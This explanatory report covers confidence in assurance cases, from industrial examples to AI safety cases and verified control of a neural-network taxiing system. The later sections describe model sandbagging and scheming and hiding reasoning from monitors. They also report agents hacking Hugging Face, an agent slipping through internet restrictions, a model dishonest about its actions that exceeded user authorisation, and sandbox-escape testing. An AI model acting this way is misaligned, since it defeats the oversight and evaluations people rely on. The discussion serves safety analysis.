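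In 2018 the engineers instead added the doubts of eliminative argumentation to a GSN diagram and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. They fixed some immediately. Others needed changes to QNX's processes, so the company sent thirteen concession requests to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it doesn't fully meet part of a standard and explains how it will fix this.

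One problem involved the rule that a QNX programmer who submits a code change for review must also publish the results of a static analysis check. For the earlier cases, the engineers had asked whether programmers followed this rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. In 2018 the engineers asked whether anyone could think of a time when the rule had not been followed. Some programmers then said that when a reviewer asked for changes, the revised code didn't always come with new results. They had worried about this for some time but thought it too minor to report.

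The engineers also questioned whether customers received the company's bulletin about safety-related bugs on time, and found that QNX had sometimes missed its own schedule. Another doubt was that fault injection, in which testers introduce errors to see how the kernel copes, might use errors unlike the random ones that occur in the field. The engineers couldn't remove this doubt because the tests weren't representative, and they have since made them more realistic. Of the three examples, this is the most like a premise built into a proof, because the earlier assurance cases had relied on a model of errors that didn't match real ones.

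Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found all three problems, although they hadn't. QNX also changed the notation and the questions at the same time, and nobody prepared a second 2018 case the old way for comparison. A fresh look after two years might have found some of the problems anyway. In the static analysis example, the new question seems to have mattered more than the notation, since the programmers already knew the answer and an engineer using any notation could have asked them. Hobbs doesn't say how many doubts the engineers raised, only that they eliminated most of them, so the effort behind each discovery is unknown. His account is more credible because he had helped develop the Bayesian method that QNX dropped, and so had no obvious reason to prefer its replacement.

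### A missing analysis in an air traffic control case

At QNX, people could often answer a doubt by asking a colleague, but sometimes the evidence needed to answer a doubt doesn't exist yet. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, propose writing the missing evidence into the argument, together with a rule for how much confidence it would add. Their example draws on experience with a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for an air traffic system.

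Controllers assign each aircraft a code, which the software uses to tell aircraft apart. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, a controller might see the altitude of one displayed for the other. The claim is that no duplicate lasts longer than a tolerable number of seconds. One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use. The reply is that the system will detect the duplicate, which can then be resolved in time.

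Software tests, simulations and historical data support the claim about detection. But the simulations may not have covered enough operating conditions. The developers based the simulation scripts on real operations, which helps, but they have no coverage analysis to show that the scripts include every hazardous scenario on their list. The argument contains two rules for this situation:

- With the scripts alone, there is at best low confidence that the simulations cover enough conditions.
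- With the coverage analysis as well, there is high confidence.

Confidence in the coverage is low because the analysis is missing. Further rules apply this result to higher-level claims, so the developers can't be highly confident that the system detects duplicates in time or that they have dealt with the doubt about arriving aircraft. Completing the analysis would raise confidence in the coverage to high, but it wouldn't resolve a separate doubt about whether the simulation models represent the real system.

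This is a good way to show developers what to do next, but it doesn't test whether eliminative argumentation finds missing assumptions. Diemert and his co-authors chose the doubts to illustrate their method and left others out for brevity. Someone also has to think of a coverage analysis before marking it as missing. Even a complete analysis would compare the scripts only with the scenarios people had already identified.

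The same limitation affects a smaller example about a sorting routine. Code inspection and unit tests give moderate confidence that the routine has no defects, and a formal proof would raise that confidence. But if the proof shows only that the output is in order, a routine that always returns an empty list would also satisfy the theorem. The proof would still raise confidence unless somebody had recorded this gap as a doubt.

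### What nineteen practitioners said

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. They averaged 16 years of experience in assurance, and nine had worked on cases for the car industry. The interviewer asked which methods they used to assess or increase confidence, what they did with the results, and what discouraged them from using such methods. Two analysts labelled the transcripts separately, agreeing on 57% of the detailed labels at first and 97% after discussing their differences.

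| Method | Practitioners who had used it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each reasoning step in turn | 5 |
| A numerical method on a real system | 2 |

Most practitioners who used defeaters found them valuable. One said defeaters had exposed about 25 problems that earlier cases had missed, but this resembles published company accounts, so it may not be additional evidence. The main complaint was that nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters. Some practitioners were also unsure whether to leave resolved defeaters in the argument. Leaving them in shows how much work the authors did, but may invite criticism from readers unfamiliar with the method. Others pointed out that an author can often reword an ordinary claim as a defeater, which makes a case look more thoroughly challenged than it is.

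Thirteen of the 19 practitioners had a negative opinion of numerical methods, including one who first heard of them during the interview. One worried that two assessors would choose different values, and asked, "then who do we trust?" Practitioners also objected to the work involved. One published method needs four numbers for every claim at the bottom of the argument and three for every claim above. For a case with 500 claims, somebody would therefore have to justify between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers.

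The interviews show what these practitioners say they do. Seventeen said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but nobody checked the projects for assumptions the assessments had missed. Diemert and colleagues also recruited people through their own professional networks, and Diemert works on eliminative argumentation, so defeaters may be less common elsewhere than the 12 out of 19 reported here. But the questions were open-ended, so some practitioners may have forgotten to mention methods they use.

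Every practitioner interviewed relied on review, but one thought the industry trusted it too much. The interviews are least informative about this method, because "review" can mean anything from correcting spelling to questioning every inference.

Diemert later used the interviews to decide what Certus, his language for expressing confidence, should be able to do. He evaluated Certus on properties such as stability, sensitivity and scalability. These describe how Certus handles the doubts people enter, so they can't show whether its users overlook fewer doubts.

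### Language models as reviewers

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can write objections much faster than a person. Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, tested an early candidate for this task, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They asked it 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, and two researchers rated each answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average rating was 1.40, which the paper compares to an A at university.

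Despite their paper's title, Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues mostly tested whether the model knew the notation. Fifteen questions were about the rules for claims, evidence and defeaters. For the other seven, the model had to write some of these elements itself, including, in one case, a sample claim and a defeater against it. A model that writes its own claim can produce one with an obvious objection. They left finding defeaters in existing assurance cases to later work.

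In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published GSN cases, including one for a pain-relief pump and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria from the GSN standard, with three kinds of prompt: a plain request, step-by-step instructions, and those instructions plus an example of a human review. Five runs of each combination of model, case, criterion and prompt produced 960 reviews.

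One researcher then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. The best combination overall was DeepSeek-R1 with instructions and an example, which averaged 1.95. The usefulness scores for two of the criteria are more relevant here. "Form" covers errors such as duplicate labels and unsupported goals, while "objections" covers whether the argument is convincing and what might defeat it. These are the scores for step-by-step instructions without an example:

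| Model | Usefulness on form | Usefulness on objections |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.55 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.85 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o | 2.15 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.20 | 3.55 |

All four models were less useful on objections, the criterion under which a reviewer would most likely report a missing assumption. One of DeepSeek-R1's better objections was that the same test logs supported two goals in the Baidu case and might not cover both the design and the operation of the software. This doubt is sensible, but it applies to almost any evidence that appears twice. The objection would have been much more valuable if it had named a driving situation that the logs left out.

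The models also made mistakes about what the cases explicitly state. The pump's case uses the label G3 for two different goals, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the first lacks support. DeepSeek-R1 got this right in one review, but Gemini listed both goals as unsupported. All four models sometimes overlooked unsupported goals, even in a case that marks them as undeveloped. Unwritten assumptions have no such mark, so they should be harder to find.

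The models had only the text of each argument, and they sometimes criticised a case because they lacked the documents it refers to. A model given only the diagram of the lift case likewise couldn't find the zero delay.

Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't calculate what share the models found. Their closest figure is that the models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels. The models also rated the cases. Their average ratings were fairly similar, but their agreement on individual ratings was close to chance. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

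All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current ones may do better. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that more research is needed to tell whether language models can perform assurance tasks.

### A card for each doubt

A doubt is of little use if it is too vague to investigate, no matter who raises it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They propose a standard form, the defeater card, for recording each defeater. They reviewed 46 papers, some from related fields such as AI documentation, and derived 16 criteria for a good record. For example, a record should state how somebody discovered the doubt, what the doubt assumes, and what risk remains after mitigation. The card arranges this information under the questions what,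 why, who, when, where and how.

One of their cards is about a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. The claim is that the drone reliably identifies all nearby hazards in the air by combining radar, a camera and the position signals that other aircraft broadcast. If another aircraft is partly hidden or the radar picture is cluttered, the sensors can disagree, and the drone may then alternate between "avoid" and "ignore".

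Under "why", the card gives the assumption behind the claim, which is that combining several sensors provides redundancy. But combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies the errors they share. The two lift controllers that read the same door switches had a similar weakness.

The remedy under "how" on the card is to limit the camera's movement so that it doesn't point too close to the sun. This should help with glare, one of the triggers on the card, but not with radar clutter or bad calibration, which the card also lists as causes. The card lists the failure of several sensors as a remaining risk, and its status is still "open". A reader can notice the mismatch because the card includes both the causes and the remedy, whereas a one-line defeater would have included only the doubt.

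A card with every field filled in can still be inconsistent. This one reports late evasive manoeuvres on two of eight test flights and the problem in 15% of 100 missions, with no explanation of how the two figures are related.

Gohar and colleagues argue that the cards help people find assumptions as well as record them, but in both worked examples, testing revealed the problem before anyone recorded it on a card. According to the drone card, engineers discovered the problem in simulated trials and confirmed it in real flights. The other example is a DNA circuit that has to respond to the order in which its inputs arrive. Its timing tolerances came from idealised conditions, and laboratory experiments showed that real reactions drifted. The claim is still plausible, since an empty box labelled "underlying assumptions" prompts an author to think of some.

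Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards covering seven systems, but leave user studies to future work. They also warn that a team could fill in cards for minor doubts and leave out the serious ones, which would make a weak case look well examined.

### Planting a missing assumption

None of these studies removed a known assumption from an assurance case and compared how often reviewers using different methods noticed it was missing. Diemert and colleagues recommend controlled experiments and large case studies to find out whether methods for assessing confidence can be trusted.

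Such a trial could use the lift's assurance case with every mention of the brake deleted. The experimenters would randomly assign reviewers either to carry out an ordinary review or to list defeaters. They would give both groups the same amount of time, so that extra time couldn't explain any difference. They would then count how many people in each group asked what holds the car when the motor is off, and how many false alarms each group raised.

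Suppose that 30% of reviewers notice the missing brake in an ordinary review and 60% notice it when listing defeaters. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 42 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total, about 84, is more than four times the number of people interviewed. Removing several assumptions from each case would reduce the number needed, but not in proportion, because a reviewer who notices one gap is probably more likely to notice the next.

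A trial with language models would be much cheaper. It would also solve the problem that Yu and colleagues had, because the experimenters would know exactly which assumptions they had removed. They would have to write new cases, since a model might remember the complete version of a published one. Whether the reviewers are people or models, the experimenters can remove only assumptions they have thought of, and these are probably easier to find than ones everyone has overlooked.

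## An AI safety case: arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities

Language models can review safety cases, and they can also be the subject of one. Developers don't specify everything a large model can and can't do before training it, so they find out afterwards, mostly by testing. If the tests show that the model can't do a particular kind of harm, the developers can argue that it is acceptable to deploy, which researchers call an inability argument. If they accept that the model could do the harm, they can instead argue that safeguards will stop it (a control argument) or that the model won't use the ability (a trustworthiness argument).

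In 2024, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a template for an inability argument about cyber misuse. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to that template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

### From a test score to a claim about harm

The template's top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two supporting claims are that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

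Further down is a claim about a test result, that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks. Barrett and colleagues would give this claim a probability of 1, because it follows directly from the test record. The doubt comes in the steps from that score to the claim about attackers, which take three things for granted:

- The tests cover the tasks that matter to an attacker.
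- The testers drew out everything the model can do.
- The model didn't underperform on purpose.

Coverage can fail when people use a model differently from the way testers did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access. These failures did not involve hidden hacking skill, but tests that miss unwanted actions could easily miss such skill too.

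Testers can also underestimate a model's ability, for instance by giving it poor tools or too few attempts. In an example constructed for this report, a model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, has about a 61% chance of failing 50 attempts in a row, and the testers may then record that it can't do the task. Someone who lets it try 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

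Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with because running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. If a model recognises a test and holds back, the score accurately records its performance but is poor evidence of what it can do. In eliminative argumentation, this doubt undercuts the inference from score to capability without challenging the score itself.

### Seven days to switch a model off

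Testers can't measure a model's skill at attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The template therefore handles novel attacks by watching for them after deployment. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of the argument with invented details. One of their claims is that detecting a new type of attack and taking the model offline will take at most seven days. It has three subclaims:

1. Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
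2. The developers revise the safety case within five days of that.
3. They take the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The case also includes a sideclaim that these activities follow one another without delay. This condition is easy to overlook, like the zero delay in the lift proof. The three limits already add up to seven days, so a weekend between two of the steps could make the claim false.

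A second branch of the argument is that an AI-enabled novel attack won't cause more than \$1 billion of harm over seven days, because no past novel attack has caused losses that large in the seven days after its detection. Even if this is true, it doesn't establish "no risk", since a loss of \$900 million would be consistent with it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the fragment considers only monetary harm and isn't a strong argument.

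They attach two defeaters to the seven-day branch. The first is that past attacks, launched without AI, went unnoticed for many weeks, which challenges the evidence that monitoring works within a day. The second is that decision makers under pressure to keep a system online have not followed shutdown protocols, which challenges a sideclaim that a successful test of the emergency protocol represents real conditions.

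The doubt about detection also affects the branch about money. The historical losses are counted from the day of detection, so they exclude any damage done in the weeks before it. A reviewer who treated the two branches as independent would miss this connection, just as an assessor might miss the door switches that two lift controllers share.

This half of the case would make sense even for a model that could invent new attacks, so it isn't really an inability argument. Barrett and colleagues describe the detection and response as a control mechanism. They also found a difficulty they couldn't resolve. If some doubt about the monitoring remains, Assurance 2.0 lets the developers accept it as a residual risk, but only after judging its likelihood and consequences. Nobody can judge these well for an attack whose nature is unknown. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience,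 so that society could absorb an attack that nobody foresaw.

### Fifty copies of one model

Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method to estimate how likely the doubts were to be right. In the usual version, experts each give an estimate, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and access to consult human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst.

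The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted toward copies whose answers varied less between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues first tried the method on 100 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. People had posted the questions after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the study. The model panel's stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely than those of the site's forecasters, so it was better calibrated, even though it lacked the later news that the forecasters could use. But a panel can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 answers had been "yes", a panel that answered 40% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, but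 its answers wouldn't have shown which questions were more likely to be a "yes".

They then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the template. The grouping in the middle column is the author's own.

| Defeater | What it challenges | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | Test coverage | 66% |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | Test coverage | 68% |
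| Developers have limited sight of how others enhance the model | Drawing out full ability | 62% |
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | Drawing out full ability | 73% |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | No deliberate underperformance | 19% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | Detection and shutdown | 71% |
| Developers have a disincentive to shut down | Detection and shutdown | 67% |
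| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | Knowledge of past attacks | 69% |

If one of these doubts has a 73% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are wrong is at most 27%, however the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of the doubts with more work, so they don't use the figures to judge the template.

It isn't clear how much the figures mean. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times, each estimate varied by only a few percentage points, which they count as an advantage. But the panel is fifty copies of one model, which share its mistakes, so its estimates can be consistent and still wrong. The wording is also a problem, because a statement such as "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is true if even one attack might. The lowest figure is a language model's estimate of how likely language models are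 to scheme, which is an odd thing to rely on. Barrett and colleagues recommend human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

### Which doubt to investigate first

For the seven-day branch, Barrett and colleagues chose seven illustrative confidence values between 0.6 and 0.9, three for the evidence and four for the sideclaims. The product rule gave about 17% confidence in the branch, and the sum of doubts gave zero. They then worked backwards and found that 95% confidence in this one small branch would require each of the seven values to be about 99.3% under either formula. They doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in a forecast about human decisions, such as whether executives will switch off a model.

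This is partly because the argument requires each of the three time limits to hold, although only the total time matters. If detection takes two days, revision three and shutdown one, the model is offline after six days, but the slow detection still counts as a failure. An argument about the total time would be fairer. In a related suggestion, Barrett and colleagues propose writing a probability of harm into the top claim and arguing for that.

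Barrett and colleagues also propose an order for investigating defeaters. Developers start with any defeater that challenges a reasoning step. Next come defeaters that would force wide changes to the system or the argument if they turned out to be right, because such changes could make other work useless. The developers rank the rest by a score:

$$\frac{w_P P + w_I I}{w_E E}$$

$P$ is the probability that the defeater is right, $I$ is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top claim, $E$ is the effort of investigating it, and the $w$ terms are weights that the developers choose. With every weight set to 1, the two doubts score

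$$\text{detection: } \frac{0.75 + 0.08}{0.6} = 1.38 \qquad \text{shutdown: } \frac{0.65 + 0.03}{0.8} = 0.85$$

so the developers would start with detection.

Impact hardly affects these scores. If both impacts were zero, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, in the same order. Barrett and colleagues notice the imbalance and advise developers to test different weights. Adding probability to impact can also give a bad order. Suppose the lift's engineers think it 90% likely that the proof file has the wrong date, with an impact of 0.01, and 30% likely that the brake is worn, with an impact of 0.5. If each takes an effort of 0.5 to check, the date scores 1.82 and the brake 1.60, so the engineers would check the date first. Multiplying probability by impact before dividing by effort gives 0.018 for the date and 0.30 for the brake, which sensibly puts the brake first.

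### A model that has the ability

Barrett and colleagues thought an inability argument might be adequate for the models of early 2025, but expected more capable models to need control or trustworthiness arguments. That need arose within about eighteen months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for what it does) for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

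Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the required safeguards depend on the model's level. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

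Nobody has published the template filled in for Astra. The following table is the author's own reading of what would happen under Assurance 2.0's rules.

| Part of the case | Value for Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model would not help attackers, even without safeguards | False | OpenAI's own finding contradicts it |
| Developers can detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days | Unsupported | It never depended on inability, but the detection doubt is still open |
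| Past losses show how much harm a novel attack could do | Unsupported | Past attackers had no such model |
| Deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Unsupported | Its main support is gone, but safeguards might still make it true |

The first claim is about a model without safeguards, so adding safeguards can't fix it. The developers would have to replace that branch with a control argument. They could keep the plan for monitoring and shutdown, along with the doubts about it.

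The top claim would have lost its support before September. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded only that Astra might have critical capabilities, but in Assurance 2.0 an unresolved doubt is enough to remove support for a claim. OpenAI also acted on the doubt before it was sure. Help Net Security reports that after 7 August the company extended its stricter monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

The three assumptions about testing matter much less here. If a model does well on a hard cyber task, the testers know it can do the task, even if their other tests are incomplete or they could have got more out of it. A low score supports a claim of inability only if all three assumptions hold. Astra's result doesn't refute an inability case for a weaker model, but such a case can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because somebody may find a better way to draw out what it can do.

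OpenAI's response is also some evidence about the shutdown doubt. The company accepted significant costs and delays to its research. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that OpenAI later cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest about its own actions in tests and had gone beyond what users authorised. Commercial pressure didn't prevent OpenAI from stopping in these cases, but switching off a model that paying customers already depend on would be a harder test.

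### The assumptions return in a control argument

A control argument for a model like Astra still needs claims about what the model can't do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company trains its frontier models without live internet access, runs them inside sandboxes (restricted computing environments), and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. If they fail, OpenAI has some reason to believe the sandbox will hold.

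The reasoning and assumptions are the same as in the cyber case. The attempts have to cover the escape routes that matter, the testers have to draw out the models' full skill at escaping, and the models mustn't hold back on purpose. The coverage assumption has already caused trouble. In September 2026, as thezvi recounts, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

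A control argument has an advantage because monitoring can still catch a model that gets through the sandbox. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. The benefit depends on the sandbox and the monitor failing for different reasons. If a model can both find a gap in the network and hide its actions from the monitor, monitoring adds less protection than it appears to.

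### Safety cases that begin before deployment

Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at deployment. In other industries, engineers start the case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and testing is only one step in the argument.

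This criticism applies well to inability arguments. If the developers did nothing to prevent a dangerous ability, they have only observed its absence in one model, and the next model may have it. A safety case that began earlier could include decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues mention changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such evidence would also help with deliberate underperformance, since a model can't hide an ability it never acquired. It would be harder to obtain for cyber attacks, because they draw on programming skills that developers want their models to have.

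Feakins and colleagues also directly criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument. Barrett and colleagues had already drafted an argument for that claim, with sideclaims and defeaters, although its details were hypothetical. The criticism is mainly about when developers build a case and how they argue, less about how they should record each assumption. Starting earlier wouldn't by itself make anyone record the possibility that the testers drew out too little of the model's capability.

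OpenAI has since moved part of the work earlier, to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, which is the opposite limitation to that of the cases Feakins and colleagues criticise. By November, OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

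The September guidelines do ask for doubts in writing. According to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team writes a dissent report on gaps in the safety case, with an independent assessment of the risk. The people responsible for the training run must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

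A dissent report resembles a list of defeaters, and the duty to respond resembles Assurance 2.0's rule for resolving them. But a defeater in Assurance 2.0 also points to a particular claim, so a reader can see what else it affects. With a report in ordinary prose, somebody has to work that out. The pause plan also requires people to know which safety cases relied on the part that failed. The headings thezvi picks out from the guidelines include dissents and "residual risk completeness", but none is specifically for assumptions. He thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement, but not an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons. That would give reviewers evidence against a claim before any harm occurred.

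Barrett and colleagues had recommended reviewers from outside the company, whereas the writer of a dissent report is a colleague. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, it will assess four claims:

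- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming don't bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Compared with anything in the 2025 fragment, these claims more directly address the assumption that a model doesn't underperform on purpose. But they aren't independent. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record from internal use and a clean result from red teaming are both much weaker evidence. The claim about detectability therefore belongs in the sideclaim of any step that relies on either one. Apollo has said that its published reports will include the questions it couldn't assess, which would at least let readers see those doubts.

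## An aircraft steered by a neural network: joining a proof to an AI safety argument

The case about cyber misuse relies on tests of a model, and so do OpenAI's claims about its sandbox. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. They propose "guaranteed-safe AI", which has three components:

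- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also describe a driverless car that completes a million test miles safely. This record suggests a low failure rate only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the tests, and they may drive more aggressively once they get used to driverless cars.

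A sceptic can reply that this problem affects proofs too. A world model of traffic also has to describe how people drive, and if that changes, the theorem will no longer be about real traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. That is a sensible standard, but somebody still needs evidence that a particular model meets it.

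### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Dalrymple launched a £59 million programme to develop these ideas at ARIA, a British government research funder. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs.

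According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency has also dropped a planned funding call for systems that control physical processes and will focus on cybersecurity first. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as an adviser. ARIA is still looking for projects and opened another round of applications on 4 September 2026.

Ammann accepts much of the sceptic's point. She writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully. She wants tools that expose hidden assumptions, and monitors that check, while a system is running, whether observations still fit the mathematical model. She adds that anyone who receives a proof needs a reason to believe it is about the system in front of them.

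### Replacing a neural network with a table

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of such a proof, although it doesn't use the term "guaranteed-safe AI". It analyses an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A camera takes a picture, and a neural network called TaxiNet uses it to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers straight, left or right, the aircraft moves, and the cycle repeats. The specification requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

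Nobody can write down a formula for every picture the camera might take. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore removed the camera and the network from the model and put measured error rates in their place. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into three bands of about 23 degrees. Using 11,108 images with known answers, they counted how often the network chose each band. These are the rates for heading:

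| Actual heading | Network reads "straight" | Network reads "left" | Network reads "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These rates go into a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The chain also includes a similar table for position, the controller's rules and a simple description of how the aircraft moves. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft breaks either limit within a given number of steps. The method works for a network of any size because the model represents the network only by its error rates.

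Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their results as graphs, but they also print the model's code, so one can work out the quickest failures by hand. The following calculation is the author's own. Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight. The controller will wrongly turn right if the network reads "on the line, pointing left", or if it reads "left of the line" together with "straight" or "left". The network reads the position as "on the line" in 84.2% of such images and as "left of the line" in 1.0%, so the probability of a wrong right turn is

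$$0.842 \times 0.304 + 0.010 \times (0.675 + 0.304) \approx 0.266$$

In the model, this turn moves the aircraft one band to the right and leaves it pointing right. A similar calculation gives a probability of 0.037 that the controller turns right again, which takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. The probability of both turns is

$$0.266 \times 0.037 \approx 0.0098$$

The equivalent failure on the left is so rare that it hardly changes the total, so the aircraft has about a 1% chance of turning too far within two steps. Leaving the taxiway takes at least three steps, and the chance of doing so in three is about 0.9%.

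The network read a right heading as left in 211 of 1,972 images, and that error accounts for almost all of the risk of turning too far. It confused the left of the line with the right in eight images. Păsăreanu and colleagues say the network doesn't make blatant errors such as this, which is nearly true of position but not of heading.

They also added a guard, which checks the values of certain neurons for patterns that tend to accompany a bad estimate. If an image fails the check, the camera takes another, and the system aborts after ten failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and on those the network's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. By the same hand calculation, the guard reduces both early failure probabilities to about 0.4%.

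The error rates come from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final result. For the 10.7% in the table, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.3% to 12.1%. This range accounts for chance in which images were sampled, but not for the possibility that the aircraft will operate in different conditions.

### An argument with four goals

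A result from PRISM needs an argument to connect it to the aircraft. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024), in *PLACIDUS*, give a GSN template for claims that rest on model checking. It divides the claim into four goals, of which the first three resemble the pattern used for Tokeneer:

1. The model represents the system's behaviour.
2. The formal specification correctly expresses the required property.
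3. The model checker found no violation.
4. The checking procedure is sound.

Murphy and colleagues describe the template as logically valid. In their example of a hypothetical system, they leave the goal about the model undeveloped, but most of the argument for the aircraft belongs under that goal.

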